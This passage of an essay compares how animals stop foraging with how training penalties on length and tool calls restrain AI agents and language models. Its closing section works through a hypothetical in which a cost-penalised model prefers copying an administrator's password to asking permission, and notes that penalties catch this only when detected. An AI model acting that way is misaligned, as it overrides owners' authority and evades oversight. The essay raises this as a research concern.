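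They also could not tell whether time or energy had limited the animals in the earlier studies. They proposed changing how quickly parents can feed themselves without changing the food available for delivery. For black terns, their model predicts that raising the net rate of self-feeding from 5 to 20 watts would increase the best flight speed from 10 to 15 metres per second. If the terns kept to the slower speed, that would count against the explanation.

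### When the same animal changes strategy

Brown's quitting rule suggests that the two strategies may be the same behaviour under different conditions. For example, an animal might gain 1 point of fitness from each kilojoule up to 600 kJ, 0.1 points from each kilojoule after that, and 0.5 points a minute from its other activities. If it gathers 2 kJ a minute, foraging beyond 600 kJ adds only 0.2 points a minute, so it stops and looks like a time minimiser. If it gathers 8 kJ a minute, further foraging adds 0.8 points a minute, so it continues and looks like an energy maximiser. If the mating season then raises the value of its other activities to 3 points a minute, it again stops at 600 kJ.

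Belovsky observed a change of this kind in pronghorn, which resemble antelopes. In the mating season, females and non-breeding males fed for 218 minutes a day, while dominant males, which do most of the mating, fed for an average of 84 minutes, close to the 69 minutes predicted for a time minimiser. The dominant males spent much of their time driving rivals away from the females. This fits a missed-opportunity cost, but Belovsky had data on only five dominant males, and feeding times can't show whether they were still hungry or had lost their appetite.

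Breeding can also make an animal forage for longer. *State-dependent foraging by caribou with different nutritional requirements* reports that females producing milk foraged for longer each day than other adults or younger animals. Where caribou could eat quickly, all three groups kept foraging after meeting their daily requirements, like the imaginary animal gathering 8 kJ a minute.

Seasonal changes are harder to interpret. Beumer, Pohle and colleagues (2020), in *An application of upscaled optimal foraging theory using hidden Markov modelling*, tracked 19 female muskoxen in Greenland with GPS collars and inferred from their movements when they were foraging. The muskoxen foraged for 69% of the time in summer and 45% in winter. A time minimiser should forage more in winter, because poorer food takes longer to supply the same energy. Beumer and colleagues conclude that the muskoxen maximised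 their energy intake in summer. No single strategy explained their winter behaviour well. Poor food probably took longer to digest, but deep snow and cold also reduced foraging, as they would if the animals were saving energy.

### Separating cost from satiation

The field evidence favours the cost view over the idea that animals eat to one fixed level. Danger reduced the energy intake of deer and elk, and dominant pronghorn ate for less time when they had rivals to drive away. But costs alone do not explain why an animal's need changes how long it forages, or why the overfed monkeys described earlier refused food for weeks. The explanation that fits best is that the benefit of food levels off, and costs determine how close to that level the animal gets.

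A direct experiment would wait until an animal stopped foraging, then offer it more of the same food in safety and without work. The animal should start eating again if work or danger had made it stop, and refuse if it had enough. The amount it ate would measure how much work and danger had reduced its intake.

An animal with a full gut would also refuse food, so the experimenter would need to repeat the test with food that had more energy in the same volume. They could also vary the danger as a further check. For each change, they would have to measure the energy eaten over whole days, not just the time spent feeding.

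| What normally ends feeding | Free, safe food offered when the animal stops | More energy in the same volume of food | More danger while feeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A set point | refuses it | daily energy intake stays the same | daily energy intake stays the same |
| A full gut | refuses it | daily energy intake rises | stays the same if there is still time to fill the gut |
| The cost of feeding | eats more | daily energy intake rises unless the benefit has levelled off | daily energy intake falls |

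The experimenter would also have to run the test in different seasons and on animals with different amounts of stored fat. A well-fed marmot in late summer might accept the free food because winter is coming, but refuse it in spring.

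## Do the limits survive when surplus can be stored or conditions change?

As the marmot's preparation for winter suggests, how much is enough depends on what an animal can do with a surplus. Where storing a surplus is advantageous, natural selection may raise the stopping point or weaken the signals that make the animal stop. When conditions change faster than a species evolves, its stopping point may no longer suit them. These cases matter to the missing-limits view, which holds that the animal limits work only under conditions that may be absent elsewhere.

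### Cavefish with large appetites

The Mexican tetra, *Astyanax mexicanus*, is a small fish that lives in rivers and, in an eyeless form, in caves. Nothing photosynthesises in the dark, so cavefish depend on food that bats and floods bring in. The floods may come only once a year, according to Dutchen's *Fat Fish Illuminate Human Obesity*.

In *Melanocortin 4 receptor mutations contribute to the adaptation of cavefish*, Aspiras, Rohner and colleagues (2015) gave laboratory-bred fish from rivers and from three caves no food for two months. The cavefish lost half as much weight as the river fish. Dutchen reports that after three months the river fish began to die, while the cavefish were still healthy.

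The researchers also let well-fed fish eat as many worms as they wanted for 24 hours. Fish from the Tinaja cave ate 276 mg and river fish ate 114 mg, adjusted for body size. A month without food raised the river fish's appetite to about the level of the well-fed Tinaja fish, but did not change the Tinaja fish's appetite.

Fish from a second cave, Pachón, ate no more than river fish, and fasting did not make them hungrier, yet they carried more than twice as much fat for their size. Each group had only six fish, so a modest effect of fasting could have gone undetected. Still, overeating can't be the only way cavefish get fat.

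Part of the Tinaja fish's appetite comes from mutations in MC4R, one of the receptors through which the melanocortin pathway suppresses feeding. The cave version of the receptor signals more weakly. Every fish that Aspiras and colleagues sampled from six other caves carried it, although three of those samples contained one fish each. Only seven of 114 river fish had even one copy. The variant is rare in rivers and nearly universal in caves, including caves that the fish colonised independently, so it probably spread because it helped its carriers survive in caves.

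Pachón cavefish can carry either version of the receptor, so the researchers could compare fish from the same crosses. Young fish with two copies of the weak version ate 20% more over a week than those with one copy. They also lost less weight when the researchers starved them for three weeks at an older age. But the difference in appetite disappeared in fish more than a year old. Even in young fish, it was far smaller than the gap between Tinaja and river fish, so other genes must account for most of that gap.

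Some of those genes affect what happens to food after the fish has eaten it. Riddle, Aspiras and colleagues (2018), in *Insulin resistance in cavefish as an adaptation to a nutrient-limited environment*, found that Tinaja and Pachón fish respond weakly to insulin, the hormone that prompts tissues to take up sugar from the blood. Eight hours after a glucose injection, blood sugar in river fish was back to normal, at an average of 126 milligrams per decilitre, while the cave populations averaged between 374 and 432.

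Tinaja and Pachón fish share a mutation in the insulin receptor. When hybrids of Tinaja and river fish could eat freely, males with the mutation weighed 27% more than males without it. To rule out appetite as the cause, Riddle and colleagues then gave each hybrid 6 mg of food a day for four months. Fish with two copies of the mutation gained 0.37 g, compared with 0.19 g for the others.

In people, the same mutation causes severe insulin resistance and shortens life. Tinaja and Pachón fish can live for more than 14 years without visible signs of ageing, so they may have evolved some protection against the usual damage.

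Weak satiation is useful to the overeating cavefish, rather than a malfunction like the hunger of children who lack leptin. A fish that may wait a year for its next large meal benefits from almost everything it can store. Selection can evidently weaken satiation, and it probably did in these caves. Cavefish that are fed worms every day in a laboratory still have this appetite, but they don't face the famines that made it useful.

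### Stores outside the body

Body fat has some built-in limits, since leptin signals how much there is and a very heavy load slows a bird's takeoff. Neither limit applies to food stored outside the body. Honeybee colonies live through the winter on honey, and many squirrels and jays hide nuts or seeds. A squirrel with a full stomach can keep burying acorns, and the buried acorns do not slow its escape from a hawk.

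It's tempting to measure such an animal's acquisitiveness by comparing its store with its needs, but some of the store will rot and thieves will take some of the rest. If an animal needs one unit of food a day for $n$ days and loses a fraction $d$ of its store each day before it eats, it has to start with

$$S = \frac{(1-d)^{-n} - 1}{d}.$$

An animal that eats one unit of stored food a day needs 150 units for a 150-day winter if none is lost. If it loses 1% of its store each day, it needs about 350 units, and if it loses 2%, it needs nearly 1,000. An observer who knew only how much the animal would eat might conclude that 350 units was more than twice what it needed, even though at a 1% daily loss it was just enough.

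Hoarding therefore largely removes the limit set by satiation, because being full doesn't indicate whether the hoard is large enough, unless the animal has another way to gauge it. The costs remain, since each trip to collect another acorn still takes energy and time and exposes the squirrel to predators. The benefit also levels off, because food left over in spring is worth little when fresh food is available. A squirrel could stop at a sensible point without ever feeling that it had enough acorns, provided that its habits reflected those costs and benefits.

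### Reindeer on St Matthew Island

An animal can also turn its surplus into offspring. Each reindeer stops eating when its rumen is full, but a well-fed female produces a calf that also eats. Satiation therefore limits how much each animal eats in a day without directly limiting how much the herd eats.

In August 1944, the US Coast Guard released 29 yearling reindeer on St Matthew Island in the Bering Sea, as emergency food for the staff of a radio station. The men soon left, and the island had plenty of lichen and no reindeer predators. The biologist David Klein estimated that there were 1,350 reindeer in 1957 and 6,000 in 1963. When he returned in 1966, he found 42, all but one of them female. USGS's *The Rise and Fall of St. Matthew Reindeer* gives 1981 as the year the last one died.

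Klein (1968, reproduced in Lee 2023) reported that the average weight of adult females in the herd fell by 38% and that of adult males by 43% between 1957 and 1963. The number of reindeer more than quadrupled over the same period, so even if each animal's intake fell in proportion to its weight, the herd would still have eaten about 2.7 times as much in 1963 as in 1957.

Many writers have treated the deaths that followed as an example of what happens when a population outgrows its food. Klein attributed them both to grazing, which had eliminated lichen as a significant part of the winter diet, and to the winter of 1963–64, which brought record snow to the nearest weather stations. None of the leg bones he examined contained marrow fat, which showed that the reindeer had starved. He thought the herd was already in trouble before that winter, because the number of calves per 100 adult females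 had fallen from 75 to 60 and the number of yearlings from 45 to 26.

Miller, Barry and Calvert, in *St. Matthew Island reindeer crash revisited*, rechecked Klein's counts and found a mistake. The figure of 75 calves came from a small sample that Klein himself had rejected as biased in 1959. The better estimate for 1957 was about 60, the same as in 1963. They also doubted the fall in yearlings, because the skeletons of reindeer that died in the crash implied about 65 yearlings per 100 females, not 26.

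Miller and colleagues concluded that the weather alone was enough to kill the herd. The herd had grown by an average of 28% a year from 1957 to 1963, which is very fast for reindeer, and grasses and sedges had spread where the lichen had disappeared. They also pointed to wild caribou on Bathurst Island in the Canadian Arctic, whose population fell by 83% in the winter of 1996–97, when there were 0.03 animals per square kilometre, compared with about 18 on St Matthew. Deep or icy snow can evidently starve a herd that has eaten little of the available food.

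They make a strong case that overgrazing alone did not cause the crash, but a weaker one that it made no difference. Nobody counted the herd between 1957 and 1963, so an average of 28% could hide a slowdown in the last year or two. Nobody measured the snow on St Matthew either. The Geophysical Institute's *Bitter weather may have wiped out reindeer* describes a later reconstruction by Klein and two climatologists, who found almost constant windstorms in February and March 1964. They concluded that deep, crusted snow had cut the reindeer off from food that was "already depleted".

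The herd on St Paul Island, also in the Bering Sea, is a better example of a population outgrowing its food. It peaked in 1938 at about the same density as the St Matthew herd, then declined over 12 years until almost no animals were left. Miller and colleagues accept that most of this decline fits what is expected of a herd that has grown too large, though they attribute the last three years of it mainly to weather.

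The growth of the St Matthew herd is therefore better evidence than its collapse. The herd could multiply 200-fold in 19 years without any reindeer needing an abnormal appetite. Satiation still limited how much each animal ate, but the herd's total consumption rose with its numbers. Satiation would have restrained that total only if something else, such as predators or a lower birth rate, had restrained the number of animals.

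### Thrifty genes and lost predators

Human weight gain is harder to judge, because biologists disagree about what the limit was. In 1962, the geneticist James Neel proposed the thrifty gene hypothesis. As *Molecular Mechanisms Against Successful Weight Loss and Promising Treatment Options in Obesity* explains it, people who stored energy efficiently in good times were more likely to survive famines, so the genes responsible became common. On this account, those genes now cause harm because food is always plentiful, as it would be for cavefish if a flood never ended.

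One objection is that the hypothesis predicts more obesity than we see. If famines had selected strongly for fat storage, nearly everyone with access to plentiful food should be obese, but *The unidentified hormonal defense against weight gain* reports that only about 600 million people worldwide are. The genetic evidence doesn't support the hypothesis well either. *The Impact of Early Human Migration on Brown Adipose Tissue Evolution* describes research on nine genetic variants that affect body mass index and show signs of positive selection. Selection had favoured the leaner version of five of them. Nine variants are a small sample, and selection may have acted on some of them for reasons unrelated to weight, but intense selection for fatness should have left a clearer trace.

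Speakman and Elmquist (2022), in *Obesity*, offer a different explanation, attributing the upper limit in the dual intervention point model described earlier to predators, which were once a serious danger to human ancestors. *Australopithecus* weighed only 29–52 kg, and *Understanding the contemporary high obesity rate from an evolutionary genetic perspective* cites isotope evidence that the extinct big cat *Dinofelis* ate it.

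Once human ancestors had better protection, a mutation that raised the upper limit on weight no longer did its carrier much harm. Speakman argues that such mutations then spread or disappeared by chance, a process called genetic drift. People today would therefore have inherited very different upper limits, and where food is plentiful, each person would gain weight until reaching their own. Unlike Neel's hypothesis, this "drifty gene" hypothesis explains why some people stay lean in surroundings where others become obese.

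As evidence for the model, Speakman and Elmquist note that Americans gain an average of 0.3 to 0.5 kg over the winter holidays and do not lose it afterwards. If the body defended a precise set point, they should lose it. This supports a wide range in which weight is unregulated, but it doesn't show that the loss of predators widened that range.

### Fat as insurance

A third explanation treats fat as insurance against an unreliable food supply. *Fatness and fitness* (Higginson, McNamara and Houston, 2016) models an animal that chooses between resting in safety and foraging where predators may attack. The animal finds food at random and becomes easier to catch as it gets fatter. The model gives the level of reserves at which the animal should stop foraging to maximise its chance of survival.

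A much simpler model gives the main idea. Suppose an animal has a probability $q$ of finding no food on any given day and carries enough fat to last $x$ days. It starves if it finds nothing for $x$ days in a row, which has a probability of $q^x$. Each day's worth of fat also adds $m$ to the probability that a predator catches it. Its total risk of death is roughly

$$q^x + mx.$$

| Food supply | Added risk for each day's fat | Best store | Risk of death at that store |
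|---|---|---|---|
| finds food on 40% of days | 0.1% | 12 days | 1.4% |
| finds twice as much food, on 20% of days | 0.1% | 24 days | 2.9% |
| finds food on 40% of days | 0.01% | 17 days | 0.2% |

The animals in the first two rows find the same amount of food on average, but the second should carry twice as much fat, only because its supply is less reliable. If people's bodies respond similarly, those who can't count on their next meal might gain weight even though they have no more food than others. The British garden birds described earlier may show the reverse, since Furness and Robinson suspected that reliable feeders had allowed them to carry less fat.

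Carrying too little fat is more dangerous than carrying too much. In the first row, an animal short by six days' worth of fat has a 5.3% risk of death, compared with 1.8% for one with six days' worth too much. Higginson and colleagues found the same imbalance in their full model. They suggest that selection against being overweight has been so weak that the immediate pleasure of eating can easily override the body's controls.

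They also found that starvation can strongly influence how much fat an animal stores even when few animals starve. In the first row, a predator is more than five times as likely as starvation to kill the animal. Starvation is rare because the animal carries enough fat to prevent it. A critic of the thrifty gene hypothesis therefore can't dismiss famine just by showing that few people died of it.

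Higginson and colleagues also use their model to argue against Speakman. When moving between foraging and resting is itself dangerous, the best strategy has two thresholds, one for starting to gain weight and one for starting to lose it. Reducing the danger from predators raises both thresholds, so the whole population gets heavier, but the model does not produce the long tail of very heavy individuals found in people.

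This is a good objection to the idea that selection sets the two limits independently. It is a weaker objection to drift, because the model calculates where selection would put the thresholds, while Speakman's argument is about what happens once selection has largely stopped maintaining one of them. The finding that extra fat does an animal little harm makes drift more plausible.

All three explanations also depend on a recent change in food. Human genes can't have changed enough in a few decades to explain the rise in obesity, so an inherited system must be producing different results in new surroundings. Human weight gain is therefore a case of a limit failing. The explanations differ on whether the limit was set high to survive famine, weakened after predators stopped being a threat, or still responds to uncertainty in a way that no longer helps.

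Some Labrador retrievers lack part of the POMC gene, which supplies some of the substances that suppress appetite, and these dogs tend to be heavier and more interested in food. Their internal limit is weaker, as it is in the Tinaja cavefish, but dogs get most of their food from people and don't have to survive a yearly famine. An owner can make up for the weak limit by measuring the dog's meals, but if the owner gives in to begging, little stops the dog from getting fat.

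### Working for chocolate that nobody will eat

People also acquire many things they don't eat. Output per hour in the United States more than quadrupled between 1950 and 2012, yet the average working year fell by less than 10%, from 1,963 hours to 1,790, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013). This doesn't prove that people work too much, since they may want to save for retirement or leave money to their children.

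Hsee, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Overearning*, designed an experiment to remove such reasons. Participants listened to pleasant piano music for five minutes and could press a key to interrupt it with a short, harsh noise like sawing wood. High earners earned a chocolate for every 20 noises they listened to, and low earners for every 120. Participants could not eat while they were earning. In a second five-minute phase, they could eat as many of their chocolates as they liked, but they knew from the start that they could not take any home.

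| | High earners | Low earners |
|---|---|---|
| Noises per chocolate | 20 | 120 |
| Chocolates earned, on average | 10.7 | 2.5 |
| Noises this implies | about 214 | about 300 |

The high earners ate only 4.3 chocolates on average and left about six, more than the one or two that might be sensible insurance. They could have earned five by listening to 100 noises, less than half the number they chose. Uncertainty about their appetites explains little of the excess, because HuffPost reports that they predicted eating 3.75 chocolates.

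Hsee and colleagues call this mindless accumulation. They argue that people work until they feel tired rather than until they have enough, so they do about the same amount of work whatever the earning rate. The averages suggest that the rate made some difference, since the high earners listened to nearly 30% fewer noises. But someone who wanted a fixed number of chocolates would have listened to 83% fewer at the higher rate.

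The next chocolate was worth almost nothing to a high earner who already had six, so even a slightly unpleasant noise should have made them stop. A defender of the cost view could say that the noise did restrain these participants, because they eventually found it too tiresome to continue, but it restrained them too late. Some participants may also have kept pressing because they thought the experimenters expected it, or because five minutes of music bored them.

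The experiment separates earning from eating, much as hoarding does. Participants ate nothing while earning chocolates in the first phase, so satiation could not tell them when they had enough. They would have had to estimate how many they would want later, and many apparently did not. Satiation worked normally in the second phase, when they stopped eating with most of their chocolates left, but that was too late to limit how many they earned.

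A second experiment tested whether thinking about the quantity would help. Participants earned jokes, which a computer then displayed over a total of three minutes, so someone who earned too many had too little time to enjoy each one. The best number was 6.6 on average, which allowed about 27 seconds per joke. Participants given no prompt earned 11.3, which left 16 seconds. Those who first considered how many they wanted earned 6.9 and reported being happier at the end.

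According to Chicago Booth Review, Hsee did not claim that these results apply directly to working life, and he hoped others would test them outside the laboratory. In the laboratory, choosing a target beforehand largely corrected the overearning. Hsee and colleagues also found that people were happier when the experimenters prevented them from earning too much, so an external limit could partly substitute for the satiation they lacked while earning.

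## Does a cost charged in training restrain an artificial agent?

Only Hsee's participants knew how much they disliked the noise, so it was hard to say how many chocolates each of them should have earned. Researchers who train artificial agents, however, set every cost and reward themselves, so they can calculate the best stopping point and compare it with what the agent learns to do.

### Artificial foragers

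Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, trained agents on the problem that Charnov's marginal value theorem solves. Each agent moved around a simulated world, 32 metres across, that contained two patches. After $n$ steps in a patch, its reward per step was

$$r(n) = \tfrac{1}{30}\,e^{-0.01n},$$

which halves about every 69 steps. The agent earned nothing outside the patches, and entering one patch restored the other to its full value. Each patch darkened as it ran down, so the agent could see how much was left. The researchers trained 12 agents for 120 million steps each, with patches at varying distances, and then tested them at four distances.

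The agents learned to leave a patch while it still held some reward. On average, they stayed about 122 steps and took about 58 more to reach the other patch. They stayed nearly 10 steps longer for each extra metre between patches, much as Cowie's great tits stayed longer when travel took more time.

To check whether the agents left at the right time, Wispinski and colleagues calculated each agent's average reward per step and found the point at which the reward from the patch fell to that average. The agents left 15.8 steps later than this. (The true error may be slightly larger, because an agent that stays too long lowers its own average, and a lower average makes the calculated leaving time later.)

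Most of the delay arose because the agents discounted later rewards, as is usual in reinforcement learning. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, for example, a reward 58 steps away is worth 56% as much as an immediate one, so the agent does better by staying longer in a fading patch. When Wispinski and colleagues recalculated the best leaving times using each agent's discount factor, the agents left 0.9 steps late on average, a delay statistically indistinguishable from zero.

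Other training methods did worse. In *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025) tried three standard algorithms on a two-dimensional version of the task. R2D2 never learned it. PPO learned to collect rewards but stayed in patches far too long, and on average it stayed longest when the patches were closest together, which is when it should have left soonest. Only DreamerV2, which learns to predict how its surroundings will change, left at about the right time, though it tended to leave late.

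Fonseca and colleagues conclude that efficient leaving comes from the ability to anticipate and not from maximising reward alone. The earlier agents are evidence against this, because they left at nearly the right time without learning a predictive model of their world. But they had 80 times as much training, and Fonseca and colleagues didn't tune any algorithm's settings, so PPO may only have needed more training or better settings.

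These experiments support a modest version of the cost view, that an agent with no body can learn to leave rewards behind when staying has a cost, if the training works well enough. But the only cost was lost time, and like Charnov's forager, the agents never stopped foraging. Both teams tested their agents at distances within the range used in training, so the results don't show how an agent would respond to a cost it hadn't encountered in training.

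### Evolution without a reward

Simulated evolution is closer to the animal case, because it has no reward for engineers to adjust. In *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier, 2023), up to 1,000 agents lived and reproduced on a grid of 80,000 cells for a million steps. An agent's energy fell by 0.025 at every step, whether or not it moved, and rose by 1 when it ate, up to a maximum of 3. Agents that kept their energy up produced slightly mutated copies of themselves, and agents that ran out died. Food grew back mainly beside other food, so an agent that ate everything around it destroyed its own supply.

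Some agents evolved to stay beside food and eat only occasionally. To measure this restraint, Hamon and colleagues put each of 50 evolved agents alone in small test worlds with different amounts of food and recorded how often it ate when food was in view. Nine ate less readily when food was plentiful than when it was scarce. The other 41 showed no significant difference.

Effort can't explain the restraint, because moving used no more energy than standing still. Being full might explain it, since an agent needed only one meal every 40 steps and gained nothing from eating when full. Eating also reduced the food available later to the agent and its offspring, which is a missed-opportunity cost. The experiment can't separate this cost from the effect of being full.

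The test worlds also provide a little evidence on whether restraint lasts. Hamon and colleagues had switched off regrowth there, so uneaten food no longer produced more food and restraint lost one of its benefits. The nine agents had inherited restraint that evolved when food regrew, and they still held back, at least for the length of the test.

This restraint was uncommon and not very stable. When the agents could reproduce in the test world with plentiful food, average consumption rose as new agents appeared, though the group later slowed down again. Three of the five original simulations ended in collapse, and the nine restrained agents came from a simulation that survived.

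In a much larger simulation, making every action use energy and water did little to limit acquisition. Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, also gave their agents limited stomachs and made resting use the least energy and water. To reproduce, an agent had to gather enough of a material called biomass. On maps with a beach, many agents wandered inland and died of thirst, leaving their biomass on dry land. Agents with a built-in compass then evolved to walk inland, collect it and return to the water. This happened in every run on the three largest maps. In one run that the paper describes in detail, the agents had cleared the entire beach by step 200,000.

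In other runs, agents that could see moved less and ate more than blind agents did, and their populations held a larger share of the world's biomass. They used less effort per unit gathered but gathered more in total. Like the reindeer on St Matthew Island, they could turn a surplus into offspring, so individual satiation did not limit the population's total consumption. A penalty on AI systems could have a similar result if it reduced the resources each task needed and people then gave the systems many more tasks.

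### Charging for length

Most experiments on cost penalties in language models penalise length. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and every extra token takes computing power. *Kimi k1.5* (2025), a technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reports that the model's responses grew much longer during reinforcement learning. Its accuracy also improved, but the developers considered the extra length expensive and thought people often disliked it.

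They added a reward for brevity. The model answers the same problem several times, and the developers compare the length of each answer, $\ell$, with the shortest and longest in the group:

$$\lambda = 0.5 - \frac{\ell - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}}.$$

A right answer receives $\lambda$. A wrong answer receives $\lambda$ only if it is negative, and otherwise receives 0, so the model can't earn a bonus by being wrong quickly. The developers multiply the result by a weight and add it to the reward for being right. For a group whose answers range from 1,000 to 3,000 tokens, the formula gives these values:

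| Length | If the answer is right | If the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | +0.5 | 0 |
| 2,000 tokens | 0 | 0 |
| 2,500 tokens | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 3,000 tokens | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, used a different formula. A wrong answer earns nothing, and a right one earns

$$1 - \alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\ell - \mu}{s}\right),$$

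where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of the model's right answers to that problem. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$, which is always below 1, sets the strength of the penalty. With $\alpha = 0.2$, a right answer of average length earns 0.9. One that is a standard deviation shorter earns 0.946, and one that is a standard deviation longer earns 0.854.

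Any right answer therefore gets a higher reward than any wrong one, but the model can still raise its average reward by giving up some accuracy. Suppose its short answers are right 85% of the time and its long answers 90% of the time. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the average reward is 0.80 for short answers and 0.77 for long ones, so training favours short answers even though they are less accurate. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the averages are 0.84 and 0.87, so training favours long answers.

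The penalty is a fraction of the reward for a right answer, so raising that reward does not weaken it relative to the reward, as would happen with a fixed penalty. The predation cost in Brown's quitting rule is similar in this respect. Both length penalties also compare a model's answers only with one another, so the standard for a short answer gets shorter as the answers do. The pressure to shorten continues until further cuts would reduce accuracy too much.

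Arora and Zanette trained a model with 7 billion parameters and compared it with the model they had started from.

| Problems | Fewer tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school word problems | about 50% | similar |
| MATH, harder problems | 30% | 1% lower |
| AIME 2024, a difficult competition | 16% | slightly higher |

The model shortened its reasoning most on easy problems, where extra reasoning adds little, and least on hard ones. The cost view predicts this, because a forager should also leave sooner when the next minute of feeding brings in less. Training took only 100 steps of reinforcement learning, so the model probably could already answer briefly and mainly had to do it more often.

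A model can also become more concise for reasons other than a penalty. *TACLer* (2026), which uses a curriculum adapted to the model, cut the length of reasoning by 42.7% on four sets of mathematics problems and raised accuracy by 11.2%. The paper suggests that practice at answering both with and without explicit reasoning made the model more concise. Comparing a model before and after training can't separate the effect of a penalty from other influences. That requires two models whose training differs only in whether the penalty is applied.

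*Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) compares training on general questions with and without a length penalty. Without the penalty, the model's reasoning stayed about the same length while its final answers grew rapidly, apparently because longer answers scored better. With the penalty, the answers were shorter and the reasoning grew longer. The paper presents this as an improvement, and it probably was, but as with the great tits, a cost on one activity led to more of another.

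### How strong the charge should be

If penalties restrain a model, a larger penalty should reduce its use of tokens further. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) tested this by changing only the strength of the penalty. At a strength of 1.0, responses became much shorter, but performance improved little over the starting model. As the penalty got weaker, responses grew steadily longer, while performance rose at first and then levelled off. The final setting was 0.33, near the point where weakening the penalty further would add length without much benefit. This is some of the best evidence that penalties in training restrain language models, because response length changed smoothly with the size of the penalty.

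The right strength for the penalty depends on the model and the problem. In *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025), a model with 7 billion parameters could shorten its reasoning by 90% on school word problems and still answer correctly, while a model with 1.5 billion parameters could shorten its reasoning much less. According to the paper, an excessive penalty can also reduce the reward for a long, correct answer almost to zero. Training then barely favors that answer over a short guess, and accuracy collapses once the model's answers are too short for it to solve the problem.

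The timing of a penalty also matters. *Kimi k1.5* reports that the length penalty could slow the first phase of training in early experiments, so the developers started without it and added it later. *Learning When Not to Act* likewise warns against penalising tool calls too early.

It is less clear what a model leaves out when it writes less. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) notes that very little research has examined how the effects of these training methods on behaviour differ. A model might cut repetition, or it might stop checking its work. Similarly, a bird could feed faster by no longer watching for hawks, and an observer who measured only feeding time would count that as an improvement.

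### Charging for tool calls

*Synthesize and Reward* explains how a reward can encourage needless tool calls. Its model earns credit for each call that matches one in a reference solution, so without a penalty it can improve its chances by making more calls. The budget mentioned earlier is meant to prevent this. Its formula is

$$B = (1+\beta)\,n_{\text{ref}},$$

where $n_{\text{ref}}$ is the number of calls in the reference solution and $\beta$ is the extra allowance. In its simplest form, the penalty for making $n$ calls is then

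$$\alpha \max(0,\; n - B).$$

Suppose a task needs four calls, each worth 0.25, and the model has made three of them. Each guess at the fourth has a 10% chance of being right. A guess adds 0.025 to the expected reward, so without a penalty the model should keep guessing until it succeeds. With $\beta = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the first six calls incur no penalty. The seventh would incur a penalty of 0.1 for an expected gain of 0.025, so the model should stop at six.

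Engineers can set this budget because they know how many calls the reference solution contains. A user's request has no reference solution, so a trained model has to judge for itself how many calls are enough. Some of the tasks in the paper need no tools, and for these the model gets a reward of 1 if it makes no calls and 0 otherwise. Of these schemes, this one comes closest to rewarding a model for leaving something alone. It teaches the model not to make a first call, but a second call doesn't reduce the reward any further.

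According to *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to reduce the resources AI systems use, a method called OTC-PO trains models to make fewer redundant tool calls without losing accuracy. It rewards both correct answers and economical tool use, so it discourages extra tool calls much as the length penalties discourage extra tokens.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always produce excessive tool use. In *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), it raised the average number of working tool calls per attempt at an arithmetic puzzle from below one to about one, and accuracy improved too. The model used the tool more because it helped. Defenders of the no-drive view can cite this result, since they expect training to strengthen whatever is useful for the task, not a general appetite for tools.

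### When the charge has gone

The cost view holds only if restraint lasts after the penalty ends. The penalty can end in different ways, most simply when training stops. Engineers usually fix a model's parameters before people use it, and nothing then subtracts reward for long answers. Arora and Zanette measured their savings after training, when the penalty no longer applied. A model with fixed parameters keeps giving short answers because training left it with that habit, just as Hamon's nine agents kept leaving food that could no longer grow back.

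A harder test is to keep training the model on new tasks without the penalty. If longer answers score even slightly better, the model will probably start writing more. The rapid growth of answers in *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* supports this, but that model had never had a penalty, so the result doesn't show how quickly a learned habit of writing short answers would fade. This matters because companies often train a model in several stages, and a later stage may omit an earlier stage's penalties.

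The restraint might also fail on unfamiliar tasks. The savings reported for the 7-billion-parameter model and for *TACLer* were all on mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong and more writing soon stops helping. A model that has learned to stop once it has solved an equation may still research a company for too long, because there is always another document to read.

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, offer the most encouraging evidence across a range of tasks. They rewarded a model for answering correctly and for keeping to a length stated in the prompt. The trained model could trade accuracy against length on many kinds of task, and a version with 1.5 billion parameters did better than GPT-4o, then a leading commercial model, when both reasoned at the same length. But the user has to state the length each time. The model has learned to follow an instruction about length, which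 is useful but different from staying brief without one because length was penalized in training. The method also sets a target length instead of a penalty that grows with length, so its success supports the satiation view at least as much as the cost view.

No published experiment appears to have trained a language model with a penalty, removed the penalty, continued training and measured how long the saving lasted. Most of the models in these studies are also small. A larger model might better retain the behavior it learned under the penalty, or might lose it sooner once it no longer increases reward.

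### Why saving tokens is different from declining power

Even a lasting habit of brevity would not necessarily make a model less acquisitive. A model uses up tokens as it writes them and can't save any for the next task, whereas money, passwords and permissions last and may be useful for many later tasks. Using tokens is like eating, and acquiring lasting resources is like hoarding. An observer can't tell from what a squirrel eats how many acorns it has stored.

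A penalty on effort, meant to make a model economical, can even make it more attractive for the model to take access that nobody gave it. Suppose a model has to change a protected file, success is worth a reward of 1, and each tool call subtracts 0.01. Asking the owner for permission and working within the rules takes 20 calls, while copying an administrator's password takes 3. If both routes succeed, the model gets 0.80 for following the rules and 0.97 for copying the password. A separate penalty for using the password would help, but only when the engineers detected its use, a weakness that defenders of the missing-limits view stress.

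It is also hard to set a suitable penalty for exceeding permissions. An engineer can reasonably want a model to use half as many tokens. Merely reducing the number of accounts it breaks into makes less sense as a goal, because whether it should use an account depends on who has authorised the access. A model that weighs the penalty against the benefit will break in whenever the benefit is large enough. Engineers need the model to stay within its authority even then, which is a different skill from making that trade-off.

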